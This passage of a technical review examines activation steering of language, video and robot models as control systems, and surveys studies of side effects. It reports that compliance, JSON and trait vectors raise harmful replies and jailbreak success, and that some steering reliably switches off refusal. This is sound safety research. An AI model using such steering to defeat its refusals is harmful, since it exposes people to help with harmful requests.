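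The paper describes the improvement with size as a scaling principle. Three sizes of one model family are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since most of the improvement came between the second and third sizes and some tasks did not follow the trend.

### The cheapest schedule of pushes

The predicted gains also show how to divide a push among the layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as the sum of the squared push strengths across layers. The lowest-energy schedule that produces a given change in the score pushes each layer in proportion to its gain.

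Suppose three layers have gains of 0, 3 and 1, and the target is a change of 1. The lowest-energy pushes are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 at an energy of 0.10. Pushing all three layers equally takes 0.25 at each and an energy of about 0.19. Pushing only the last layer takes a push of 1 and an energy of 1, ten times the minimum.

The results in GPT-2-large were similar. The schedule from the reduced model needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Equal pushes at all layers often needed two to five times as much, and pushing only the last layer often needed about ten times as much. Energy grows with the square of a push's strength, so two to five times the energy means pushes about 1.4 to 2.2 times as strong.

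The saving may not have required a reduced model. The formula's only input is the gain at each layer, which an operator can measure directly with two runs per layer, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did to check their predictions. The measured gains had a correlation of 0.995 with the predicted ones, so they would give almost the same schedule. Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the reduced model only to set the proportions between layers, and found the overall strength by trying different values in the full network. Using less energy also may not disturb the network less, since a push of 0.3 is larger relative to the short activation vectors of early layers than to the longer ones of late layers.

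The test also covers only part of what a deployed controller has to do. The target changes in the score were between 0.05 and 0.2. Nettasinghe and Joseph judged success by this internal score and did not check whether the pushes changed any generated text. The schedule is open-loop, meaning it does not adjust to feedback from the network.

They also pushed only the last token and held the vectors of all the other tokens fixed. This introduces no error within one forward pass, because earlier tokens cannot attend to the last one. But the push also changes the keys and values cached for later tokens, which the reduced model does not model.

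### Activation-LQR

Activation-LQR, the method whose error bound appeared earlier, adds feedback and does test generated text. The letters stand for linear quadratic regulator, a standard design method from 1960. The designer writes a cost that adds up two penalties over all the layers:

cost = Σ (Q × deviation² + R × push²)

A large Q makes the controller track the target closely, and a large R makes it apply smaller changes to the activations. Given a linear model of each layer, the method works backwards from the last layer to find the gains that minimise the total penalty on tracking error and the size of the changes.

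Suppose the activation is a single number, every layer doubles any deviation, and Q and R are both 1. The best gain at the last controlled layer is 1, which keeps the deviation the same size instead of doubling it. One layer earlier, the best gain is 1.5, because the next layer will double any remaining deviation. If each layer halved deviations instead, the best gain would be 0.25 at the last controlled layer and about 0.26 one layer earlier, since the network would remove most of the deviation by itself. The linear model therefore provides information that a method acting on each layer separately lacks.

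Skifstad and colleagues set the target at each layer to a chosen multiple of the distance between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The push is then

u = (target - v·h) K v

where h is the last token's activation, v is the steering vector with length one, and K is the matrix of gains. Since K and v are both fixed in advance, Kv is a stored vector. At each layer, the controller measures how far the activation falls short of the target and adds that multiple of the stored vector. With K equal to the identity matrix and a target of zero, this would be directional ablation.

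This model keeps the full width of the last token's vector, unlike the 32-dimensional model. It simplifies the network by treating each layer as linear and leaving out how pushes accumulate over the other tokens. Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them for every prompt. The Jacobians of different prompts were less similar in the middle layers, so a reused gain is more likely to be wrong there. The controller can correct some of the resulting error because it measures the activation again at each layer.

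In one experiment, models were prompted 500 times with "Once upon a time" while being steered towards a concept, and another language model judged whether each story contained it. A higher target generally produced more stories with the concept, but the relation between target and frequency differed between concepts. An operator would therefore have to calibrate the target separately for each behaviour, because the linear model predicts activations, not how often a behaviour will occur.

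Skifstad and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives their main results for toxicity and truthfulness, listing each value before and then after steering. Perplexity comes from the toxicity test and MMLU from the truthfulness test.

| Model | Toxic output (%) | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
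| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

The toxicity test ran 1,000 prompts five times each and used a separate classifier to judge the continuations. For Llama-3-8B, the figures correspond to about 257 toxic continuations out of 5,000 without steering and 6 with it. MMLU changed by about one point or less on the four models in this test. Skifstad and colleagues describe the increases in perplexity as minimal. That is fair for Qwen2.5-32B but not for Gemma, whose perplexity rose by 37 per cent, to the highest value of any method they tried on that model. They also say that perplexity played no part in tuning, but according to the caption of their results table, they chose the reported settings partly to keep it acceptable.

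The truthfulness score is the share of answers a trained judge rates truthful multiplied by the share rated informative, so a model cannot do well by refusing to answer. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The two larger Qwen models improved most, but each lost about seven points on MMLU. It is odd for a model to become more truthful and get more factual questions wrong. The steering vector may partly represent a tendency to reject the most familiar answer, which would help on TruthfulQA and hurt on other tests.

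The best way to judge what the linear model contributes is to compare Activation-LQR with Setpoint-PID, another controller that Skifstad and colleagues tested. Setpoint-PID tracks the same targets with online feedback but has no model of the layers. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced toxicity to 0.66 per cent, while Activation-LQR reduced it to 0.12 per cent. On Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 0.28 and 0.22 per cent. PID Steering, which adds stored pushes regardless of the input, reduced toxicity to 0.70 per cent on Llama-3-8B and did not reduce it at all on Qwen2.5-14B. Measuring the current activation therefore seems to account for much of the improvement on some models, and the linear model for some of the rest.

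However, Activation-LQR had higher perplexity than Setpoint-PID on three of the four models, so some of its advantage may come from steering harder. Skifstad and colleagues argue that the linear model gives a better balance between steering and fluency, and report that on small models Setpoint-PID often could not match Activation-LQR's toxicity without a large rise in perplexity. The same doubt applies to the truthfulness results, because on Qwen2.5-32B Activation-LQR scored higher than Setpoint-PID on truthfulness (84.7 against 78.5) but lower on MMLU (75.4 against 79.2).

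### Reducing 88 million dimensions to 64

Activation-LQR needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as the activation has numbers. A video generator's activations are too large for this. In *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculate that the activation at one layer of Wan 2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model, contains 87,859,200 numbers for a 41-frame clip. One such matrix, a Jacobian, would take more than 30 petabytes of storage.

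The researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one concept, record the difference in activations for each pair, and keep the 64 directions that account for most of these differences. They then measure how small changes along those directions travel from one layer to the next, which gives 64-by-64 matrices. A video model starts from random noise and refines it in several passes through its layers, so the reduced model's time steps run through every layer of one pass and continue into the next.

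In the main experiments, the controller measures the video activations but adjusts the vectors that represent the text prompt. These vectors are much smaller, and the layers use them as input while generating the video. Someone using a toy model would have to assume the link between the text vectors and the video activations, whereas Hong and colleagues measure it in the network.

They choose directions using differences between prompts, which show where a concept appears in the activations but not everything that a push will disturb. The GPT-2 model avoids this weakness. Their version of the error bound includes one term for effects from outside the 64 directions and another for the part of the concept that the reduction discards. They also warn that poorly chosen prompt pairs could miss a relevant direction altogether. They justify reusing the matrices with a weak test, which shows that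 Jacobians from 20 prompts resembled one another more than random matrices did.

The controller still worked well on its main measure. On Wan, it reduced the average share of videos with prohibited content over five categories from 36.9 to 14.6 per cent, while the best alternative method reduced it to 26.1 per cent. Pornographic videos fell from 50 to 9.5 per cent, and videos that violated copyright or trademarks from 71 to 37 per cent. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, a second model, the average fell from 31.5 to 12.2 per cent. The exception was terrorism, where a competing method did better, with 16 per cent against the controller's 24 per cent, but the reported margin of error implies only about 25 videos in that category. GPT-4o judged all the videos.

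The steered videos also resembled the originals less than those from the other methods did. On a measure that compares written descriptions of the original and steered videos, the controller scored 0.61 on Wan, while the other methods scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes needed to remove harmful content. That is plausible, since a method that leaves a violent video almost unchanged will score well on similarity. But both safety tests used harmful prompts, so we can't tell from them which changes were necessary. A test on harmless prompts would help, because any large change to those videos would be undesirable.

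### Robot controllers and a test for steerability

Most of these results depend on a classifier or another language model to judge success. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, by Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), measures success more objectively, by whether a robot in a simulator completes a task, such as putting two objects in a basket. World action models predict what a robot's camera will see next and choose the robot's movements.

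The researchers made the tasks harder by moving the camera, changing the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the camera image. They then compared two ways of steering the model's activations back towards those from undisturbed runs: a fixed vector and a controller computed on a reduced model, built much as for video. The table gives average success rates in per cent, each with a standard error of roughly four or five points.

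| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Reduced-model controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
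| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

On Cosmos-Policy, the controller helped against all three disturbances, even though Hong and colleagues had built each reduced model on one task and reused it on four others. But the fixed vector did better than the controller against image noise. They suggest that noise shifts the activations in such a clear direction that adding a fixed vector is enough. Given the margins of error, most of the differences between the two methods are suggestive at best.

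Feedback had its clearest advantage over the fixed vector on LingBot-VA. With image noise, the fixed vector reduced success from 59 to 38 per cent, whereas the controller reduced it only to 56 per cent. Neither method helped much with the other disturbances. The controller pushes less as the reading approaches its target, which may explain why it did less damage when steering helped little.

Hong and colleagues had expected LingBot-VA to respond poorly. Before steering, they compressed the activations to three dimensions and measured how well a flat boundary could separate disturbed runs from undisturbed ones. The separation was clear for the other two models but weak for LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering brought larger improvements where the separation was better. An operator could run the same check before building a controller. The evidence is limited, however, because Hong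 and colleagues also used this analysis to choose groups of tasks with similar activations, and they know of no interpretable way to predict which tasks will belong together.

### An equation for steering strength and behaviour

The models so far predict activations, whereas *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) predicts behaviour from the steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues asked language models whether they would make statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each question followed up to 128 exchanges in the prompt in which the assistant answered in character. They also added a steering vector for the persona, with strength m, and recorded the probability p of an answer in character.

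Their equation is

log(p / (1 - p)) = a m + b + γ N^(1-α)

where N is the number of earlier exchanges. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50 per cent. The constant b is the model's initial inclination, a is its sensitivity to steering, γ is the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence for the persona, and steering as a change in how likely the model considered the persona beforehand.

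Suppose a = 2, b = -4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are -4 with no examples, 0 with 16 and 2 with 36, or probabilities of about 2, 50 and 88 per cent. Steering with m = -1 subtracts 2 from the log-odds, so it takes 36 examples instead of 16 to reach 50 per cent. With 16 examples, this steering lowers the probability from 50 to 12 per cent, but with no examples the same steering lowers the probability by less than two percentage points. Steering at a constant strength therefore changes the probability by very different amounts at different points in a conversation.

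At steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. High correlations are fairly easy to get when probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, but the equation also predicted the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.97 on the 8B model.

This is probably the closest a simple equation for behaviour has come to passing the test that a toy controller must pass. Bigelow and colleagues derived the equation's form from theory rather than from the network's layers, but fitted its four parameters to the network's responses to real pushes on its activations. The earlier exchanges resemble a conversation that gradually draws a model into a role. But the experimenters wrote those exchanges and made every answer fit the persona, while in a real conversation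 the model's own replies become part of the evidence. The equation also fits averages better than individual responses.

Bigelow and colleagues did not test a controller, but an operator could use the equation as one by counting the in-character exchanges and choosing m to cancel their effect. In the example, keeping the log-odds at -4 requires m = -3 after 36 exchanges and m = -5 after 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, the equation worked for strengths between -3 and 3 for some personas and only between -1.5 and 1.5 for others. With much stronger pushes, the probability approached 50 per cent regardless of the examples.

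Under the equation, a stronger negative push always makes the persona less likely, but in the network, a push far outside the valid range brings the probability back up towards 50 per cent. A feedback controller that responded to this increase by pushing harder would raise the probability further, and an integral term would keep strengthening the push.

Even at moderate strengths, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, which Bigelow and colleagues found by searching. On some models, including phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect on behaviour. A new model therefore needs a search for a suitable layer and a new fit, and there may be no steering effect to fit.

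### A switching model of reasoning

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fits a model to recorded activations, whereas Carson's severity equation was not based on data. The recordings cover about 40,000 transitions between sentences, collected from eight language models as they reasoned through test questions. The state is the final layer's activation vector at the end of each sentence, compressed to 40 dimensions that keep about half of the variance.

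The fitted model has four regimes, each with its own linear rule for how the state changes and its own amount of noise. At each sentence, the system stays in its regime or switches to another. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest the regimes may correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring, or getting stuck in a failed line of reasoning. On trajectories left out of the fit, the model explained about 68 per cent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 per cent for a single linear rule.

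A controller designed on one language model would probably not suit another, because the dynamics apparently depend more on the network than on the subject of the questions. The switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems explained 73 per cent of the variance on the same task and 65 per cent on a different reasoning task. When the same fitted model was applied to Mistral-7B, it explained 48 and 37 per cent.

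In a case study, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and followed each run for about 50 sentences. A reduced model with three regimes predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the false claim, with 88 per cent accuracy for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma. Simpler baselines were less accurate, although the paper's text and table give different figures for some of them. Such forecasts could be useful as warnings.

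In the case study, Carson and Reisizadeh intervened with pieces of text. They did not push on the activations or test a controller, and their equation has no term for a push. It describes how the state tends to move by itself along the directions in which the activations vary most, so it may leave out directions that a controller would excite. The state is also taken from the final layer, whose output helps select the next token but does not enter the cache, so a push there could affect later sentences only by changing which tokens the language model generates. To design an activation controller from this equation, someone would first have to push on earlier layers in each regime and measure how the following sentences change.

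## Measured side effects on ability and untargeted behaviour

A controller can have its intended effect on a model and still harm the model's other abilities or behaviour. Skifstad and colleagues found that Activation-LQR made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much more truthful but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general ability, by about seven points. Researchers detect only the side effects they test for, and for a long time they tested mainly general ability.

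### How researchers measure side effects

The simplest way to measure side effects is to give the steered and unsteered models the same ability test, such as MMLU or GSM8K, and compare the scores. Perplexity gives a rough check on fluency. To test safety, researchers send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers. They often send harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

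Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, define specificity as the extent to which steering changes only its target. They recommend testing unrelated abilities, then the behaviour most closely related to the target, and then that related behaviour again under unfamiliar or hostile prompts. Of the twelve earlier steering papers and benchmarks they checked, eight measured fluency or ability, two examined related behaviour at least partly, and none tested it under hostile prompts.

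To build a cross-effect matrix, a researcher steers one behaviour at a time and scores many others, so that each row lists the measured effects of one steering vector. This takes far more computing than an ability test, but it can reveal side effects that nobody expected.

### Safety losses that ability tests miss

Goyal and Daumé tried to fix overrefusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect proper refusals, they included harmful requests that the model should still refuse among the examples used to find each vector, and they chose the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests. They tested five methods of finding a vector on four models. The table gives their results for one of these methods, the difference of means, as percentages before and after steering.

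| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to the same requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 58 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 → 86 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 95 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 54 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

With the Qwen vector, unsafe replies to jailbreaks rose from 40 to 56 per cent (last column). Someone who saw only the first three columns would probably approve the vector. All five methods weakened every model's resistance to jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

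The ability results are a little less reassuring than Goyal and Daumé suggest. They found no statistically significant loss of ability except with one trained vector on Qwen, which cut MMLU from 62 to 33 per cent and badly damaged fluency. But a test of 500 questions can't rule out a seven-point fall on Llama 3.1 8B, which would matter to an operator if it were real.

The researchers explain the weaker resistance to jailbreaks using activations at layer 20 of Qwen, where a jailbreak moves a harmful request towards the region that harmless requests occupy. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken request too. They found a similar pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory. The models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

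In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might install for ordinary commercial reasons. One made the model more compliant. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and of a helpful answer. The other made the model reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. They then sent three models 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The figures below are percentages.

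| Model | Harmless requests refused, before → after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before → after JSON steering | Harmful replies, no steering | Harmful replies, compliance vector | Harmful replies, JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9 → 6 | 61 → 74 | 0 | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 → 0 | 63 → 69 | 2.0 | 38.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 → 1 | 69 → 81 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 15.5 |

On Llama 3 8B, compliance steering removed only two unnecessary refusals per hundred harmless requests and added about 36 harmful replies per hundred harmful requests. This is perhaps not very surprising, since the vector is the reverse of a refusal direction. The JSON result is more worrying because output format has no obvious connection with safety.

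The JSON method also sets its push by measurement:

h' = h + (z - u·h) u

Here u is the unit-length JSON direction, and z is the average reading on prompts that ask for JSON. This is proportional control with a gain of 1 and a set point of z. The controller brings the JSON reading at that layer to exactly z, but it would not detect that the model had become more likely to help with a crime.

Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each next token. The difference was largest over the first few tokens of a reply and then quickly levelled off. They suggest that the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses or answers. If steering makes an apology less likely as the first word, the model continues from whatever it wrote instead. A controller's average push over a whole reply could therefore be a poor measure of the harm it does. They also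 report that including harmful prompts when building the compliance vector reduced the damage, though they call this work preliminary.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. None of the vectors was aimed at refusal. With plain harmful requests, steering changed the rate of harmful replies by only 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. With two simple kinds of jailbreak, the average changes were larger, reaching 20.6 points on Qwen2.5 14B. Individual vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50.

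Some of these effects make intuitive sense, because a more sycophantic model is usually more compliant. It is less intuitive that vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights both made models refuse more harmful requests. The second vector also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so the lower rate of harmful replies was not purely a gain in safety.

Li and colleagues ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and describe the scores as virtually unchanged, which is true for the larger models. On Qwen2.5 14B, the self-awareness vector lowered MMLU from 78.2 to 77.2 and left TriviaQA at 62.8. But jailbreaks succeeded 80 per cent of the time with that vector, a harm that ability tests alone would not have shown.

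The effect of steering on MMLU scores differed between models. Scores fell by up to 8.5 points on Llama 2 7B, while one vector raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B by 12.3 points. Gemma 7B scored 22 per cent with and without steering, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so its score could hardly reveal a loss. The TriviaQA scores of all four Qwen models were identical to one decimal place under every vector listed. That would be odd for an intervention that changes refusals, and the test may not have registered the steering.

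### SteeringSafety and entanglement

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, first released as SteeringControl, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviour, using 17 datasets that cover harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or make the model answer harmful requests.

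Entanglement measures side effects as the root mean square change in score across all datasets outside the targeted category. This is the square root of the average squared change. If four scores change by 6, -8, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 5. An improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. A fall of 20 points on one dataset out of 16, with no change on the others, also gives 5, so a modest figure can hide a large loss on one dataset.

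Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2 per cent whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10 per cent on Llama in the worst case and around 5 per cent on the other two models. Making a model answer harmful requests also made it more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so testing one model would have given an operator the wrong direction for the other.

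Siu and colleagues also divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. For making models answer harmful requests, the best method's ratio was between 6.0 and 9.4. For reducing hallucination, the ratio was below 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement is a root mean square and can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead interpret it as entanglement outweighing the improvement. Their results suggest that current steering is much better at switching off refusal than at making a model more accurate.

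### A matrix of 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these side effects so far. It tested 67 behaviours chosen in advance, from concision and use of analogies to recognising harmful intent, on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector and added it to the activations at every token, at one layer near the middle of the network.

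They first found how strong the intervention could be before the text broke down, accepting a strength if perplexity rose by no more than 20 per cent and the text did not become too repetitive. They then chose five strengths within that range and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts covered coding, emotional support, creative writing, questions about documents, ambiguous requests and borderline-harmful requests. In total, there were about 128,000 replies per model. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply from 1 to 4 on nearly all the behaviours.

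Each entry in the matrix is a slope. Suppose steering towards thoroughness at strengths of -0.04, -0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 gives average scores for initiative of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 5 points per unit of strength, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.08, gives a total effect of 0.4 points. Ong and colleagues fitted a slope for every prompt, averaged the slopes and applied a correction for testing thousands of pairs.

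They counted a behaviour as steerable only if its vector reliably changed it, which left 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours as sources. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

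One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Vectors tend to make the model either more expansive, with more initiative, examples and explanation, or more terse. Response length explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects, so the pattern is not just a matter of length. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern, which suggests that adding a single "elaboration" variable to a toy model would leave out many side effects.

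A language model's scores are weaker evidence than human ratings. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with Gemma 4 on the replies it rescored. But when one of the paper's authors rated replies without seeing the scores, Gemma 4 met the preset standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The matrix is therefore more reliable for ranking side effects than for measuring how much a user would notice.

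### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

Operators need a check that takes less work than generating 128,000 replies. A common one is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. If a new vector has a cosine near 0 with the refusal direction, an operator might conclude that it won't affect refusal.

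Side effects between two behaviours often differ depending on which one is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs with significant effects both ways. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, can't predict both signs correctly for these pairs because it gives the same value in both directions.

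They then tested how well similarity predicted the effects of behaviours left out of the fit. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6 per cent of the variance on Gemma 3 4B, 1 per cent on Gemma 3 12B and 19 per cent on Qwen. The highest figure was 23 per cent, on Gemma 3 12B, from a version that corrects for directions in which activations already vary a lot. Even that overstates the method's performance, because they chose the best version for each model after seeing the results. In another test on Gemma 3 4B, they steered each behaviour at its own layer instead of a common one, and similarity explained none of the variance.

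Li and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about refusal. In one of their jailbreak tests, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variance in the vector's effect on harmful replies for five of the six models, but only 2 per cent for the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B. Ong and colleagues ran three versions of a test with 26 vectors on Gemma 3 4B and found correlations of only 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 between this cosine similarity and the effect on refusal.

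The two groups measured different things, using different models and layers. Li and colleagues used only nine vectors per model and measured success with jailbreaks, where a small push can determine whether the model refuses. Ong and colleagues scored refusal over all six prompt sets, only one of which contained borderline requests, so there was less refusal to change. It seems reasonable to treat strong overlap with the refusal direction as a warning, but weak overlap should not be taken as reassurance.

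As a stronger test of this explanation, Li and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction. If overlap caused most of the harm, this should have eliminated most of the harm. On Qwen2.5 14B, the average change in jailbreak success fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points in one test, and reductions of 15 to 25 per cent were typical. So the overlap contributes, but most of the effect on refusal arises in some other way. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed.

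Two other experiments support this. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods makes its vector perpendicular to a direction for proper refusal, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the direction of an untargeted behaviour from a steering vector at every layer. The vector still produced its intended behaviour, but it could also produce the untargeted one.

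### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecast follows the push through the network instead of comparing two steering vectors. They train it only on ordinary replies, without steering. For each behaviour they fit a probe r, a direction that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from those at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier. The forecast effect of vector v on that behaviour is

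effect ∝ r · (Wv)

Suppose activations contain just two numbers, with steering vector v = (1, 0) and probe r = (0.2, 1). The dot product of v and r is 0.2, so steering should strengthen the behaviour that r detects. But if the layers between the steering and the probe turn v into Wv = (0.8, -0.3), the dot product with r becomes 0.16 - 0.3 = -0.14, and steering should weaken that behaviour. The method can also predict that steering behaviour A affects B differently from how steering B affects A, because it represents the steered behaviour by a steering vector and the affected one by a probe.

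Ong and colleagues tested this small reduced model on behaviours left out one at a time. They included only the affected behaviours that their probes could detect reliably (42, 37 and 46 of the 67). The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steered behaviour, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
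| New steered behaviour, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| New affected behaviour, cosine similarity | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| New affected behaviour, forecast | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The forecast was clearly better than ordinary cosine similarity, but the corrected version of cosine similarity roughly matched it in two of the six comparisons. Given the measurement noise, a perfect forecast would have reached correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. For the 10 per cent of effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Ong and colleagues call side effects "remarkably forecastable", which is too strong when the forecast got between a fifth and a third of these signs wrong, though it could still help an operator decide what to test first.

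The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behaviour than on the vector. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did, but producing that ranking requires steering the network many times.

Ong and colleagues also replaced Wv with the actual change in activations after steering. The rank correlations hardly improved on two of the models, and one of them fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. Most of the error therefore comes from the probes, not from the linear approximation between layers. This is consistent with Nettasinghe and Joseph's accurate gain predictions for GPT-2-large, which predicted another activation reading rather than a behaviour. A controller designer could accurately model how steering changes activations throughout the network and still not know how it will change the text.

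### Why some methods appear to have small side effects

There is also decent evidence that steering can have few side effects. Lu and colleagues reported no loss of ability from activation capping at their best setting. Siu and colleagues found that reasoning was stable, and most of Goyal and Daumé's vectors left plain refusal almost intact. Selective steering also seems to help keep open-ended replies coherent. One approach steers only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary, such as one between honest and dishonest activations. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, this preserved general knowledge and the quality of open-ended answers better than steering every token equally, though both approaches largely restored the intended behaviour.

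Steering strength explains part of the disagreement. Siu and colleagues normally rejected vectors that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. But weaker steering doesn't always reduce the harm per point of improvement. Ong and colleagues found that most effects were close to proportional to strength within the range that kept text fluent. If steering improves the target by 1 point and harms another behaviour by 0.25, halving both effects gives 0.5 and 0.125, so the harm per point of improvement stays the same.

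Steering only the inputs that need it can reduce these side effects. Siu and colleagues tested a version with a trigger, which applies steering only when the prompt resembles those it is meant for. For harmfulness, this was as effective as steering without the trigger and caused much less entanglement, meaning change in untargeted behaviours. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the trigger. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination made the model more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests, even with the trigger. Selective steering also depends on the trigger being accurate, and Goyal and Daumé's activations suggest that a trigger is likely to misjudge jailbreaks in particular.

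Side effects also depend on the layer and the model. Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B at layer 19 of 28, while Ong and colleagues used layer 13. Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in a third of pairs on Gemma 3 4B but in about half on the other two models, and showed that differences in the sensitivity of their tests did not account for this. Larger models were not reliably safer to steer. In one of Li and colleagues' jailbreak tests, steering changed the success rate by an average of 1.4 points on Qwen2.5 3B, 13.5 on the 7B model, 20.6 on 14B and 12.7 on 32B.

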